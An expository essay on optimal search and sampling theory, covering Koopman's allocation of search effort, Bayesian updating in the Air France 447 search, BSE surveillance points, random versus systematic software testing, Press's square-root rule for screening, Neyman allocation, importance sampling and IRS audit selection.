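A farm visit with a good test largely settles whether that farm is infected, but a patrol aircraft can sweep the same stretch of sea several times and still miss a submarine. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked for the US Navy during the Second World War, developed a theory of how to divide effort when a search can miss its target. Lawrence Stone later gave it a general mathematical treatment in *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975).

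In the simplest model, the searcher moves at random within a place, so later sweeps partly repeat earlier ones. Let one unit of effort be just enough to cover the whole place once if no sweeps overlapped. Now split an effort of z into m small pieces, each covering a random fraction z/m of the area. The chance that every piece misses the target is (1 − z/m)^m, which approaches e^(−z) as the pieces get smaller. If the target is there, the search therefore finds it with probability

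1 − e^(−z)

One unit of effort finds the target 63% of the time, two units 86% and three units 95%.

If place i holds the target with probability pᵢ, an effort of zᵢ there contributes pᵢ × (1 − e^(−zᵢ)) to the overall detection probability. The gain from a little more effort is the derivative of this, pᵢ × e^(−zᵢ). If a unit of effort costs cᵢ, the gain per euro is

pᵢ × e^(−zᵢ) / cᵢ

When the gain from an extra euro is higher in A than in B, moving a euro from B to A raises the overall detection probability. The searcher can keep improving the plan this way until the gain from an extra euro is equal in every place that receives any effort. The remaining places get nothing, because even the first euro spent there would gain less. Since returns diminish everywhere, a plan that meets these conditions is the best possible. The ranking rule for farms is a special case in which further visits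 to a farm after the first add nothing.

For example, suppose a target is in A with probability 0.7 and in B with probability 0.3, effort costs the same in both, and the searcher has two units to spend. The best plan satisfies

0.7 × e^(−a) = 0.3 × e^(−b), with a + b = 2

Taking logarithms gives a − b = ln(7/3) = 0.85, so a = 1.42 and b = 0.58. The probability of finding the target is then 0.663, compared with 0.632 for an even split, which ignores the difference in probability between the groups, and 0.605 for spending everything on A.

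How far to concentrate depends on the size of the budget.

| Total effort | Best split (A, B) | Best split detects | Even split detects | 70:30 split detects | All effort on A detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 27.5% | 22.1% | 24.9% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 1.42, 0.58 | 66.3% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 60.5% |
| 10 | 5.42, 4.58 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 70.0% |

The searcher should put the first 0.85 units into A. After that, further effort gains as much in B as in A, so the rest should be divided equally. A small budget should therefore go entirely to A, while a large one should be split almost evenly. Dividing effort in proportion to probability happens to be close to optimal for two units, but it gives B too much of a small budget and too little of a large one.

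### After a failed search

A search that finds nothing still provides information, because it makes the places searched less likely to hold the target. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of place i is its old probability multiplied by the chance that the search would have missed the target there, divided by the sum of the same products over all places:

new pᵢ = pᵢ × e^(−zᵢ) / (p₁ × e^(−z₁) + p₂ × e^(−z₂) + …)

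If the searcher spends two units on A and finds nothing, the probability of A falls from 70% to 24% and that of B rises from 30% to 76%. If a search using the best split finds nothing, the two places are equally likely. When effort costs the same everywhere, a searcher can reach this split by always working in the place that currently seems most likely and updating the probabilities along the way. This method requires a record of past effort, so searchers who cannot remember their earlier checks need a different plan, which follows a square-root rule.

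If the target may be in neither place, a failed search also raises the probability that it is absent, as a null result does in a disease survey. Suppose the probability of absence is 20% before the search and the other 80% is divided 7:3 between A and B. If a search with the best split of two units fails, the probability of absence rises to 43%.

Searchers used this kind of updating to find Air France flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ships listened for the beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. French accident investigators then asked Stone and colleagues at the consulting firm Metron for a map of where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes how they made a first estimate from the aircraft's last known position,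 data on earlier crashes and the drift of floating debris. They then lowered the probability that the wreck was in each area already searched, and lowered it more where the search was more likely to have found it. In April 2011 a new search based on this work found the wreck after about a week.

The listening search had covered the area where the wreck lay, but the beacons had apparently failed. If searchers believe that a pass has an 80% chance of detecting a wreck and it finds nothing, they cut the odds on that area to a fifth of their previous value. If the beacons are silent, the real chance of detection is zero and the odds should not change. Stone and colleagues also drew a map assuming that both beacons had failed, and its peak was close to the wreck.

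### Points for cattle tests

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, formerly OIE) once had rules on BSE, or mad cow disease, that gave each tested animal points according to how much evidence the test provided. OIE's *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (2022) divides cattle into four groups. Clinical suspects show behavioural or neurological signs consistent with BSE. Casualty slaughter covers animals that cannot stand or walk, or that farmers send for emergency slaughter. Fallen stock are animals that died or were killed outside normal slaughter. The fourth group is routine slaughter.

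The points also varied with age and were highest for animals between four and seven years old. A country with more than a million adult cattle needed 300,000 points under the stricter of two standards.

| Animal aged four to seven | Points per test | Tests needed for 300,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical suspect | 750 | 400 |
| Casualty slaughter | 1.6 | 187,500 |
| Fallen stock | 0.9 | 333,333 |
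| Routine slaughter | 0.2 | 1,500,000 |

One clinical suspect therefore counted as much as 3,750 animals from routine slaughter. The stricter standard required 95% confidence of detecting BSE at a design prevalence of 1 case per 100,000 adult cattle. The sample-size formula gives −2.996 / −0.00001, or about 300,000 random draws with a perfect test, which matches the target. A point is thus worth roughly one perfect test on an animal drawn at random. Healthy animals at slaughter earned much less than a point, probably in part because most infected cattle die or go to slaughter before any test can detect the disease.

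The points measured evidence but did not account for cost. Under the probability-per-cost rule, testing a fallen animal aged four to seven is better value than testing one at routine slaughter only if it costs less than 4.5 times as much. The OIE warned that samples from farms cost more and that owners need persuading, so this limit can matter. For a clinical suspect, the limit is 3,750 times as much, so suspects should be tested first at almost any cost.

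But a country cannot decide how many clinical suspects to test, because it depends on farmers and vets to notice and report them. A vet who wrongly classed an ordinary sick cow as a suspect would also earn the country hundreds of points for very little evidence. Under the rules, countries were supposed to sample at least three of the four groups, to avoid relying on one. They also had to investigate every clinical suspect, even after reaching their target.

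WOAH's members adopted new BSE requirements in May 2023, according to WOAH (2025). The revised chapter, WOAH's *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (2023), dropped the points and the targets and sets no quota of tests. Surveillance now concentrates on animals whose signs or history suggest BSE. Fallen stock and animals that cannot stand are included only if common causes do not explain their condition, and healthy animals at routine slaughter are no longer included.

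The revision's ranking of groups makes sense, since a single suspect provided more evidence than thousands of healthy animals, but the revision also removed the output-based part of the standard. Under the old rules, a country that reached its target without finding a case could state the prevalence it had tested for and its level of confidence. The new rules set neither a prevalence nor a confidence level. A country's official risk status now depends on an assessment of whether infected material could be recycled through cattle feed, on continued surveillance, and on the country's history of cases.

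The European Union still tests more widely. It requires tests on all fallen stock and emergency-slaughtered cattle above a certain age, whatever their clinical history, and its programme also covers healthy slaughtered cattle (Moyen and Ortiz Pelaez, 2024, *New BSE surveillance provisions*). EASVO, the European association of state veterinary officers, summarizes a European Food Safety Authority opinion on whether the EU should adopt the WOAH approach. Because classical BSE has almost disappeared from Europe, the change would mainly reduce detection of atypical BSE, which seems to arise spontaneously. The opinion recommends that any new EU rules keep the tests on older fallen and emergency-slaughtered cattle. These tests can find an infected animal even if nobody noticed its signs in time.

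### Cheap random tests and expensive systematic ones

A software tester can generate inputs at random, or first analyse the program to choose inputs worth trying. The analysis makes each test more informative but slower. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculate how slow tests chosen this way can become before random testing finds more errors in the same time.

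In this model, a program's inputs fall into k groups, and the inputs in a group either all reveal the same error or reveal none. A random test takes one unit of time and is equally likely to pick any input, so it often lands in a large group that earlier tests have already covered. A systematic test takes c units of time and picks a group at random from those not yet tested. After n units of time, the systematic tester has covered n/c groups and found, on average, a share n/(ck) of the errors.

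The random tester finds a given error with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the share of all inputs that reveal it. If q is the share for the hardest error to hit, the random tester finds at least this proportion of the errors on average. Systematic testing can match that only if

c ≤ (n/k) / (1 − (1 − q)^n)

Above this limit, random testing finds more errors on average. Below it, either method may be better, because the other errors may be easier to hit at random than the hardest one.

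When all groups are the same size, the limit is exact. In Böhme and Paul's example, 15 of 1,000 equal groups contain errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, random testing has found about eight errors and systematic testing six. At 1,600 units both have found 12. From then on systematic testing is ahead, because random tests increasingly repeat earlier ones.

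In another example, a tester has one hour to exercise as many as possible of a program's million paths, the different sequences of instructions it can follow. A random test takes 10 milliseconds and has a 1 in 100 million chance of following the rarest path. The formula limits a systematic test to about 100 times that duration, or about one second. The probability-per-cost rule explains this limit. Each systematic test has on average a 1 in a million chance of following any particular path, which is 100 times the random test's chance of following the rarest one, so it can take up to 100 times as long.

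The limit is higher when errors are hard to hit. Böhme and Paul simulated a program with 1,000 groups, a few huge and most tiny, and placed 20 errors mainly in the small groups. Random testing found fewer than three errors in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing could take 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors in the same time.

Böhme and Paul also consider a tester who wants to cover a given share x of all inputs, where testing one input covers its whole group. The limit then depends only on x and is approximately 1/(e × x × (1 − x)). A systematic test may take at most 4.1 times as long as a random one for 90% of inputs, and at most 37 times as long for 99%. These limits are loose, since in the simulations systematic testing lost its advantage at 99% coverage before its tests took seven times as long. Real tools would probably lose it sooner, because no tool knows the true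 groups and the last few are usually the slowest to reach.

A tester can also combine the methods, starting with random tests and switching when the expected wait for a new group exceeds the time a systematic test would take. This applies Koopman's principle of spending each unit of effort where it currently gains most. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of equal size, and a random test takes one unit of time while a systematic test takes five. The tester should switch after random tests have covered 800 groups. Covering all 1,000 takes about 2,600 units on average, compared with 5,000 for systematic testing alone. In practice the tester does not know the sizes of the groups, so Böhme and Paul propose predicting when the next discovery will come from the lengthening gaps between earlier ones.

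## Sampling when earlier checks are not remembered

A vet who has tested a farm crosses it off the list, but an airport that picks passengers for an extra search may keep no record of whom it has searched, so it can search the same innocent traveller repeatedly. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, calculated how to target searches without such a record. If one person is nine times as likely as another to be the offender, the airport should search that person only three times as often.

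### The square-root rule

In Press's model, exactly one of N people is an offender, and the searcher knows the correct prior probability pᵢ that it is person i. Each check draws one person, choosing person i with probability qᵢ. People already checked can be drawn again, so this is sampling with replacement. For now, checking the offender always identifies them.

If the offender is person i, each check finds them with probability qᵢ, so the search takes 1/qᵢ checks on average. Weighting each possibility by its prior gives

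expected number of checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

Under uniform sampling, every qᵢ is 1/N, and the sum is N because the priors add up to 1. Under sampling in proportion to risk, qᵢ = pᵢ, so each of the N terms equals 1 and the sum is again N. Proportional sampling finds a high-risk offender quickly, but this gain is exactly cancelled by the checks it repeats on innocent people with high priors when the offender is someone else.

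The best plan minimizes the sum while keeping the total of the qᵢ at 1. The standard method is to add the constraint to the sum, multiplied by an unknown constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier), and set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero:

−pᵢ/qᵢ² + λ = 0, so qᵢ = √(pᵢ/λ)

Since λ is the same for everyone, the sampling probability is proportional to the square root of the prior. Scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives

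qᵢ = √pᵢ / (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)

and the expected number of checks becomes (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)². This is a minimum because every term pᵢ/qᵢ is a convex function of qᵢ.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, and 100 of them are each nine times as likely to be the offender as any of the other 900. Each of the 100 then has a prior probability of 1 in 200, and each of the 900 has 1 in 1,800, so the offender is equally likely to be in either group.

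| Plan, without records | Share of checks on the 100 | Average checks if the offender is among the 100 | Average checks if among the 900 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Square root | 25% | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Proportional to risk | 50% | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

Other researchers reached the same rule while studying different problems. Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020), in *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?*, credit Rajesh Sundaresan with deriving it for someone who guesses a secret without remembering earlier guesses. Snider (2010), in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target*, derived it for a target hidden in space. When the target's position follows a bell curve and the searcher must get very close to see it, the best distribution of search points is a bell curve about 1.4 times as wide.

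The square-root rule is best when the aim is to minimize the average number of checks. Kumar and colleagues also consider aims that penalize long searches more heavily. If the penalty grows roughly with the square of the search's length, the best sampling probability is proportional to the cube root of the prior. In the example, the airport would then check a high-risk person only about twice as often as a low-risk one.

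### What records are worth

A searcher who records every check never has to examine anyone twice. Checking the 1,000 people once each in random order takes about 500 checks on average, half as many as uniform sampling without records. Checking them in order of risk takes about 300 on average, 50 if the offender is among the 100 and 550 otherwise. Targeting therefore saves 200 checks with or without records, provided that a searcher without records uses the square-root rule. The lack of records is the only reason proportional sampling loses its advantage.

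Bounds that Kumar and colleagues attribute to Erdal Arıkan imply that square-root sampling, which does not remember earlier checks, takes at most 1 + ln N times as many checks as the best ordered search, where N is the number of people. This limit is 7.9 for 1,000 people and 14.8 for a million. The actual factor is only 2 when everyone has the same prior, but it comes close to the limit when risk falls with the square of a person's rank, so that the second most likely person is a quarter as likely as the first and the third a ninth as likely.

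A searcher who counts the checks but doesn't record who was checked can still recover some of the loss by changing the sampling probabilities during the search. The square-root rule assumes that these probabilities stay fixed, a condition that *Optimal potentials for diffusive search strategies* (2016) states explicitly. In the example, the best plan of this kind draws only from the 100 high-risk people for the first 219 checks and then uniformly from everyone. It needs about 710 checks on average, compared with 800 for the square-root rule.

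*Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (2016) applies a similar idea to several searchers who cannot communicate. Each searcher picks a random box from a range at the front of a row and widens that range with every pick. It remembers only how many picks it has made. With many boxes and many searchers, this is nearly as fast as a plan in which each searcher remembers every box it has opened.

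Investigators sometimes have good reasons not to keep full records. Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, notes that researchers have studied independent random guesses for cases where memory is limited or the guessers cannot synchronize. Press adds cases where there are too many possibilities to list but a computer can still draw from them. For security checks, privacy may be a more important reason than either of these.

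Records also help only if a clean result stays true. A farm that tested negative this morning is probably still uninfected this afternoon, but a passenger whose bag was harmless last month could carry a weapon today. If the unit is one passenger on one trip, last month's search covered a different unit, so crossing the passenger off the list would be a mistake. Records help most when the search is for a lasting trait, such as membership of a smuggling ring, that a check would reveal on any day.

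### Checks that can miss the offender

Press extends the model to checks that may fail to recognize the offender. If a check of person i succeeds with probability sᵢ, which is the test sensitivity for that person, the average wait becomes 1/(qᵢ × sᵢ). The same derivation then gives a sampling probability proportional to

√(pᵢ/sᵢ)

People who are harder to recognize therefore get more checks. If two people have the same prior, but a check always recognizes one and recognizes the other only a quarter of the time, the second should get twice as many checks. Under the probability-per-cost rule for farms, by contrast, low test sensitivity moves a farm down the ranking. The rules differ because their aims differ. Vets with a fixed budget can leave out the difficult farms, but Press's searcher continues until the offender is found, so neglecting people who are hard to recognize lengthens the search.

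Missed detections also reduce the value of records, because even a searcher who remembers everything must go back to people already checked. With records, the best plan is to check whoever has the highest current probability of being the offender multiplied by the test sensitivity. In the example with 1,000 people, square-root sampling takes 2.7 times as many checks as this plan if the test is perfect. This falls to 1.5 times at a sensitivity of 50% and 1.2 times at 10%. Snider goes further, arguing that when recognition is unreliable, there is no reason to avoid a spot just because a few looks there failed. This is a reasonable approximation at a sensitivity of 10%, but not at 90%, where one clean check is strong evidence that the person is not the offender.

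These calculations assume that errors in repeated checks of the same person are independent. Carlo Graziani, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening* (2009), called that assumption naive. He also objected that the model has no false positives. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the 800 checks in the example would produce about eight false alarms before finding the offender.

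### A fixed number of checks

An airport with a limited number of searches may care less about the average time to discovery than about the chance of stopping an attacker before the plane leaves. *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2011), a reply to a later article by Press, distinguishes minimizing the time to detection from minimizing the probability of escape.

They can lead to opposite plans. Michael Adda, another commenter on Schneier's post, pointed out that if an airport can check only K of N passengers before a flight, it should check the K with the highest priors. In the example, checking the 100 high-risk people finds the offender half the time, compared with 10% for 100 people chosen at random. Repeated checks are not a problem there because nobody passes through the checkpoint twice for the same flight.

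Even without records of earlier checks, it is better to concentrate a small budget on the people most likely to be the offender. The table gives the chance of finding the offender within a set number of draws, assuming that the test is perfect and that the same person can be drawn more than once.

| Number of checks | Uniform | Square root | Proportional to risk | High-risk people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
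| 100 | 10% | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 74% | 71% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 96% | 91% | 50% |

With 100 checks, the best of the four plans is to ignore 900 of the 1,000 people. Its average time to discovery is infinite, though, because half the time the offender is among those 900 and is never found. Proportional and uniform sampling have the same average time to discovery, but proportional sampling is more than twice as likely to find the offender within 100 checks and less likely to do so within 3,000. As in Koopman's theory of search, concentrating checks helps most when the budget is small.

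### More than one offender, or none

The assumption of a single offender matters as much as the missing records. Suppose a population of a million people has 1,000 offenders, 500 of them among 100,000 high-risk people. The relative risk is still nine. Checking only high-risk people finds a first offender after about 200 checks on average, compared with 360 for proportional sampling, 600 for square-root sampling and 1,000 for uniform sampling. Repeats are rare in so large a group, and each check has the same small chance of success, so the searcher should always check where that chance is highest.

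Police searches for weapons are closer to this case, because many people carry them and officers want to find as many as possible. According to *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, officers in one set of stops frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks.

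There may also be no offender, in which case the search never succeeds. Snider suggests that a searcher who has made more than about twice the expected number of checks should suspect that the target is absent or the priors are wrong. That threshold is rather low, because in the example square-root sampling would fail to find a real offender in 1,600 checks about 14% of the time, even with correct priors.

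### Profiling and random checks

News reports often gave Press's result a much broader meaning. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* reported that choosing people to screen by ethnicity is no more effective than random checks. UT Austin Computer Science's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) made a similar claim. Press himself went further in 2010, when the newspaper Dawn quoted him as saying that with "any profiling at all", screening quickly becomes less effective than random sampling.

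That statement is false in Press's own model. The 2009 paper is about strong profiling, which it defines as screening at least in proportion to risk. Milder profiling beats uniform sampling whenever people differ in risk and the priors are correct. In the example, any plan that gives the 100 high-risk people between 10% and 50% of the checks needs fewer than 1,000 checks on average. Above 50%, profiling is worse than uniform sampling. At 75%, it needs about 1,870 checks on average. If earlier checks are recorded, or if the budget is small and fixed, even strong profiling can beat uniform sampling by a wide margin.

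The result still corrects a mistake in earlier work on profiling, which the economist John Knowles told Scientific American in 2009 had tended to assume away the waste from repeated checks. The gain from the square-root rule is small when differences in risk are modest. If the 100 people are each only twice as likely as the others to be the offender, the rule reduces the average from 1,000 checks to 986.

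Such small gains also depend on knowing the risks. Scientific American's *Face Value* called accurate estimates of who is likely to be a terrorist "a tall order". If a planner assumes a relative risk of nine, square-root sampling beats uniform sampling only when the true relative risk is above three. If the supposed risk factor does not predict risk at all, square-root sampling needs 1,120 checks on average, compared with 1,000 for uniform sampling. Proportional sampling would need 1,640, so the square-root rule also limits the damage from an exaggerated risk estimate.

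Press told the magazine that the rule would weaken profiling so much that the benefit might no longer justify the social harm, and that he thought it didn't. In the example with a relative risk of nine, the search is 20% shorter, but each innocent person in the high-risk group faces three times as many checks as anyone outside it. The mathematics can't settle whether that is justified. The calculation also assumes that the offender does nothing to get into the low-risk group.

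## Finding an event and estimating how often it occurs

The plans described so far are designed to find an event quickly or cheaply. Measuring how often it occurs requires dividing the sample differently.

### The best sample for each aim

Suppose a tax office receives 10 million returns. A tenth of them are high-risk, and 1% of these hide a serious fraud. Among the other nine-tenths, only 0.01% do. The overall rate is

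10% × 1% + 90% × 0.01% = 0.109%

The high-risk group holds 10,000 of the 10,900 frauds, so an office that wants to find one should audit only that group. If an audit always detects fraud when it is present, 299 audits in the group give a 95% chance of finding one, while random auditing needs 2,747 for the same chance. But about 1% of the targeted audits will uncover fraud, and using that figure as the national rate would overstate it ninefold.

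The office could allow for the size of the group by multiplying the group's 1% fraud rate by its 10% share of all returns. The result, 0.100%, is close to the true rate, but only because the other returns happen to include few frauds. The sample contains no information about those returns. If their fraud rate were 0.1%, the overall rate would be 0.19%, but the estimate would still be 0.100%.

To measure the overall rate, the office has to draw at random from both groups and weight each group's fraud rate by its share of all returns. The variance of this estimate is

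W₁² × S₁² / n₁ + W₂² × S₂² / n₂

where W is a group's share of the population and n is the number of audits in it. S is the standard deviation of a single audit's result, which is √(r(1 − r)) for a group with fraud rate r. Like the expected number of checks in Press's model, the variance is a sum of constants divided by quantities with a fixed total. The same derivation shows that it is smallest when each n is proportional to W × S. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who developed it in 1934.

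In the example, W × S is 0.1 × 0.0995 = 0.00995 for the high-risk group and 0.9 × 0.0100 = 0.00900 for the rest, so the high-risk group gets 52.5% of the audits. The low-risk group gets almost half, although it holds only 8% of the frauds. Its fraud rate is 100 times lower, but its standard deviation is only 10 times lower because it falls with the square root of the rate. The low-risk group is also nine times as large, which nearly offsets its lower standard deviation. Consistent with the square-root rule, each high-risk return is therefore about 10 times as likely to be audited as a low-risk one.

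The table compares several ways to split the audits. The relative standard error is the standard error divided by the rate itself.

| Share of audits in the high-risk group | Audits for a 95% chance of a find | Audits for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on average (random sample) | 2,747 | 91,600 |
| 52.5% (Neyman allocation) | 563 | 30,200 |
| 90% | 331 | 77,400 |
| 99% | 302 | 690,000 |
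| 100% | 299 | impossible |

Neyman allocation needs a third as many audits as random sampling. Almost all of that reduction comes from moving audits to the high-risk group. If the office knew the groups but sampled each in proportion to its size, it would still need 90,900 audits.

The formula uses the rates that the office wants to measure, so the office has to start from a guess or a small pilot survey. The split doesn't need to be exact, because any share between 25% and 80% for the high-risk group requires less than half as many audits as random sampling. Above 80%, the number of audits needed for the estimate rises steeply. Moving from 90% to 99% reduces the number of audits needed to find an event by 29 but multiplies the number needed to estimate how often it occurs by nine.

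When audit costs differ between groups, the best sample size for each group is proportional to W × S / √c, where c is the cost of one audit in that group. Quadrupling a group's audit cost halves its sample under this formula, but could remove the group from the plan under the probability-per-cost rule.

### Reweighting the results

Suppose the office audits 15,000 returns from each group and finds 150 frauds among the high-risk returns and two among the rest. The raw rate is 152 in 30,000, or 0.51%, which is about 4.5 times too high. Each high-risk return had a 1.5% chance of entering the sample (its inclusion probability), so each fraud found there represents 1/0.015, or about 67, frauds in the population. Each low-risk return had a 1 in 600 chance, so each fraud found there represents 600. The estimated total is 10,000 + 1,200 = 11,200 frauds, a rate of 0.112%.

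This calculation is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated total = y₁/π₁ + y₂/π₂ + …

The sum runs over the units in the sample, and πᵢ is the inclusion probability of unit i. The value yᵢ can be 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, or an amount such as the unpaid tax. Unit i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and then adds yᵢ/πᵢ, so on average it adds yᵢ. The estimator is therefore unbiased, which means its average over all possible samples is the true total. This holds even if the office has sorted the returns badly, as long as every return has a known inclusion probability above zero.

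The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator applies the same idea to sampling with replacement. If each of n draws picks unit i with probability qᵢ, the estimated total is the average of yᵢ/qᵢ over the draws. For a small sample from a large population, the two estimators give almost the same answer, because πᵢ is then close to n × qᵢ.

An unbiased estimator can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the office makes 10,000 audits, but only 10 of them are in the low-risk group. In 999 surveys out of 1,000, it finds no fraud among those 10 and estimates a rate of about 0.1%. In the remaining survey it finds one fraud, which counts for 900,000, and the estimate rises to about 9%. The average over all these surveys is the true rate, 0.109%, but no single survey gives that estimate.

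### Importance sampling

An engineer who simulates a power grid, or a tester who sends prompts to a language model, draws inputs from a probability distribution rather than a fixed list of units. The event rate p is the probability that an input drawn from this distribution causes the event.

With n plain draws, the relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) for a rare event. Bringing it down to 10% takes

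n ≈ 100/p

draws, enough to see about 100 events. That is about 33 times as many draws as a 95% chance of seeing one event requires. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the case of an event with a probability of one in a billion, which would require 100 billion draws.

Importance sampling draws instead from a distribution in which the event is commoner, called the proposal. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the original distribution and Q(x) its probability in the proposal, and let f(x) be 1 if the input causes the event and 0 if it does not. The estimate of p is the average over the draws of

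f(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the weight of the draw. An input that is ten times as likely under the proposal as under the original distribution counts for a tenth of an event. To see that the estimate is unbiased, multiply each possible value by the probability of drawing it and add up over all inputs:

Σ Q(x) × f(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ f(x) × P(x) = p

Q(x) cancels out, provided that it is above zero for every input that can cause the event.

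The variance does depend on the proposal. For a single draw it is

Σ f(x) × P(x)² / Q(x) − p²

This falls to zero if Q(x) = f(x) × P(x)/p. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) credits this result to Kahn and Marshall. This proposal draws only inputs that cause the event, in the same proportions as the original distribution. Every term then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing p and every input that causes the event, but a good proposal comes close to it. The tax office cannot come close because it has no way to tell fraudulent low-risk returns from honest ones, so it has to use almost half its audits on a group with few frauds.

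### Two ways to fail

Owen's lecture includes a software project of ten tasks, some of which can't start until others finish. Each task takes a random time, and the project lasts 18 days on average. It lasted more than 70 days in two of 10,000 plain simulations, which suggests a probability of 0.02%.

Owen first tried a proposal that made all ten tasks four times as long on average. One of the 10,000 draws then had 43% of the total weight. The effective sample size, a common measure of such imbalance, was 4.9. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it gives the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. The weight of a draw is the product of ten ratios, one per task, each between 0 and 4. A draw in which all the tasks are short can therefore have a weight of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

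Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. This limited the weights to 4⁴, or 256. With 200,000 draws, the estimated probability was 0.0032%, with a relative standard error of about 1%. Plain sampling would have needed about 1,200 times as many draws for the same precision. The earlier plain sample had produced two events in 10,000 draws, which gave an estimate six times too high.

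The other failure occurs when the proposal misses a region where the event happens. In Owen's example, two independent quantities each follow a standard bell curve, and the event occurs when the larger exceeds 6. Either quantity can exceed 6, so the event has two separate regions. An adaptive method, which shifts the proposal after each round toward the most extreme draws so far, settled on one region and produced an estimate of about half the true probability. The draws would not have revealed the error, because they all came from that region and a standard error calculated from them would look small.

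The estimator in that example was still unbiased, because the proposal could have drawn from the other region. Almost every run gives too low an estimate, and an extremely rare run offsets this with an enormous weight, as in the tax survey with 10 low-risk audits. A researcher who sees no huge weights may have a good proposal, or may not have drawn any of the inputs that would carry them.

Hesterberg's remedy, a defensive mixture, takes a share λ of the draws from the original distribution and the rest from the proposal. The combined probability of any input x is then at least λ × P(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the estimate's variance in large samples is at most 1/λ times that of plain sampling, however poor the proposal. Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In a search, λ is the share of the budget spent on random sampling.

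The mixture also helps when one sample is used to estimate several quantities. In one of Hesterberg's examples, a proposal centred on the top 1% of a bell curve reduces the variance of the estimated tail probability by a factor of 37, but multiplies the variance of the estimated mean by 1,433. When 10% of the sample is drawn at random, the error in the tail probability grows by only about a tenth, and the variance of the mean falls to about four times that of plain sampling.

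Drawing part of the sample at random helps less in finding a region that nobody has thought of. If such a region has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and 1,000 of the 10,000 draws are random, those 1,000 draws have a 1% chance of hitting it. Where engineers know of several ways a system can fail, they can give each its own proposal distribution and sample from a mixture of them. Owen mentions an electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail.

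### US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has traditionally used separate audits for the two aims. Operational audits collect unpaid tax and concentrate on returns that a scoring formula marks as likely to need a large correction. Research audits use a stratified random sample to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both aims. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already had, as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year, a selection method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It received the results with a year's delay, so the first two years' choices were random. The researchers ran every method on 20 random subsets of the data.

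All the targeted methods used a model that predicted each return's correction from 500 items of information. The greedy method audited the 600 returns with the highest predicted corrections. A second method chose 10% of its audits at random and the rest greedily. Both methods then estimated the average correction by applying the updated model to every return.

The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into groups by predicted correction. It draws more often from the groups with higher predictions and picks at random within each group. Every return therefore has a known probability of being selected, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator applies.

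In the table, bias is the average gap between the estimated and true correction, and spread is the standard deviation of that gap across the 20 subsets. Both are percentages of the true value.

| Audits and estimate | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Greedy, model estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
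| Greedy with 10% random, model estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Adaptive bins, set for lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Targeting more than tripled the tax found and spared many honest taxpayers an audit. The targeted methods' confidence intervals for revenue overlap, so choosing one that supports an unbiased estimate seems to sacrifice little revenue. Adaptive bins also gave a less variable estimate than the random 10% alone, because they used all 600 audits.

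The greedy method with 10% random audits gave the most accurate estimates, even though they were biased. Its typical total error (the square root of squared bias plus squared spread) was about 10%, compared with about 15% for random audits and 25% for the steadier version of adaptive bins. The model has an advantage because it also learns from earlier years, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimate uses only the current year's audits.

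Henderson and colleagues nonetheless consider the model's estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. US government guidelines from 2018 also required "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments. The objection is reasonable, because an agency can calculate the spread from its own sample and reduce it with more audits, but the researchers could measure the bias only because they knew the result for every return, including those the method had not selected.

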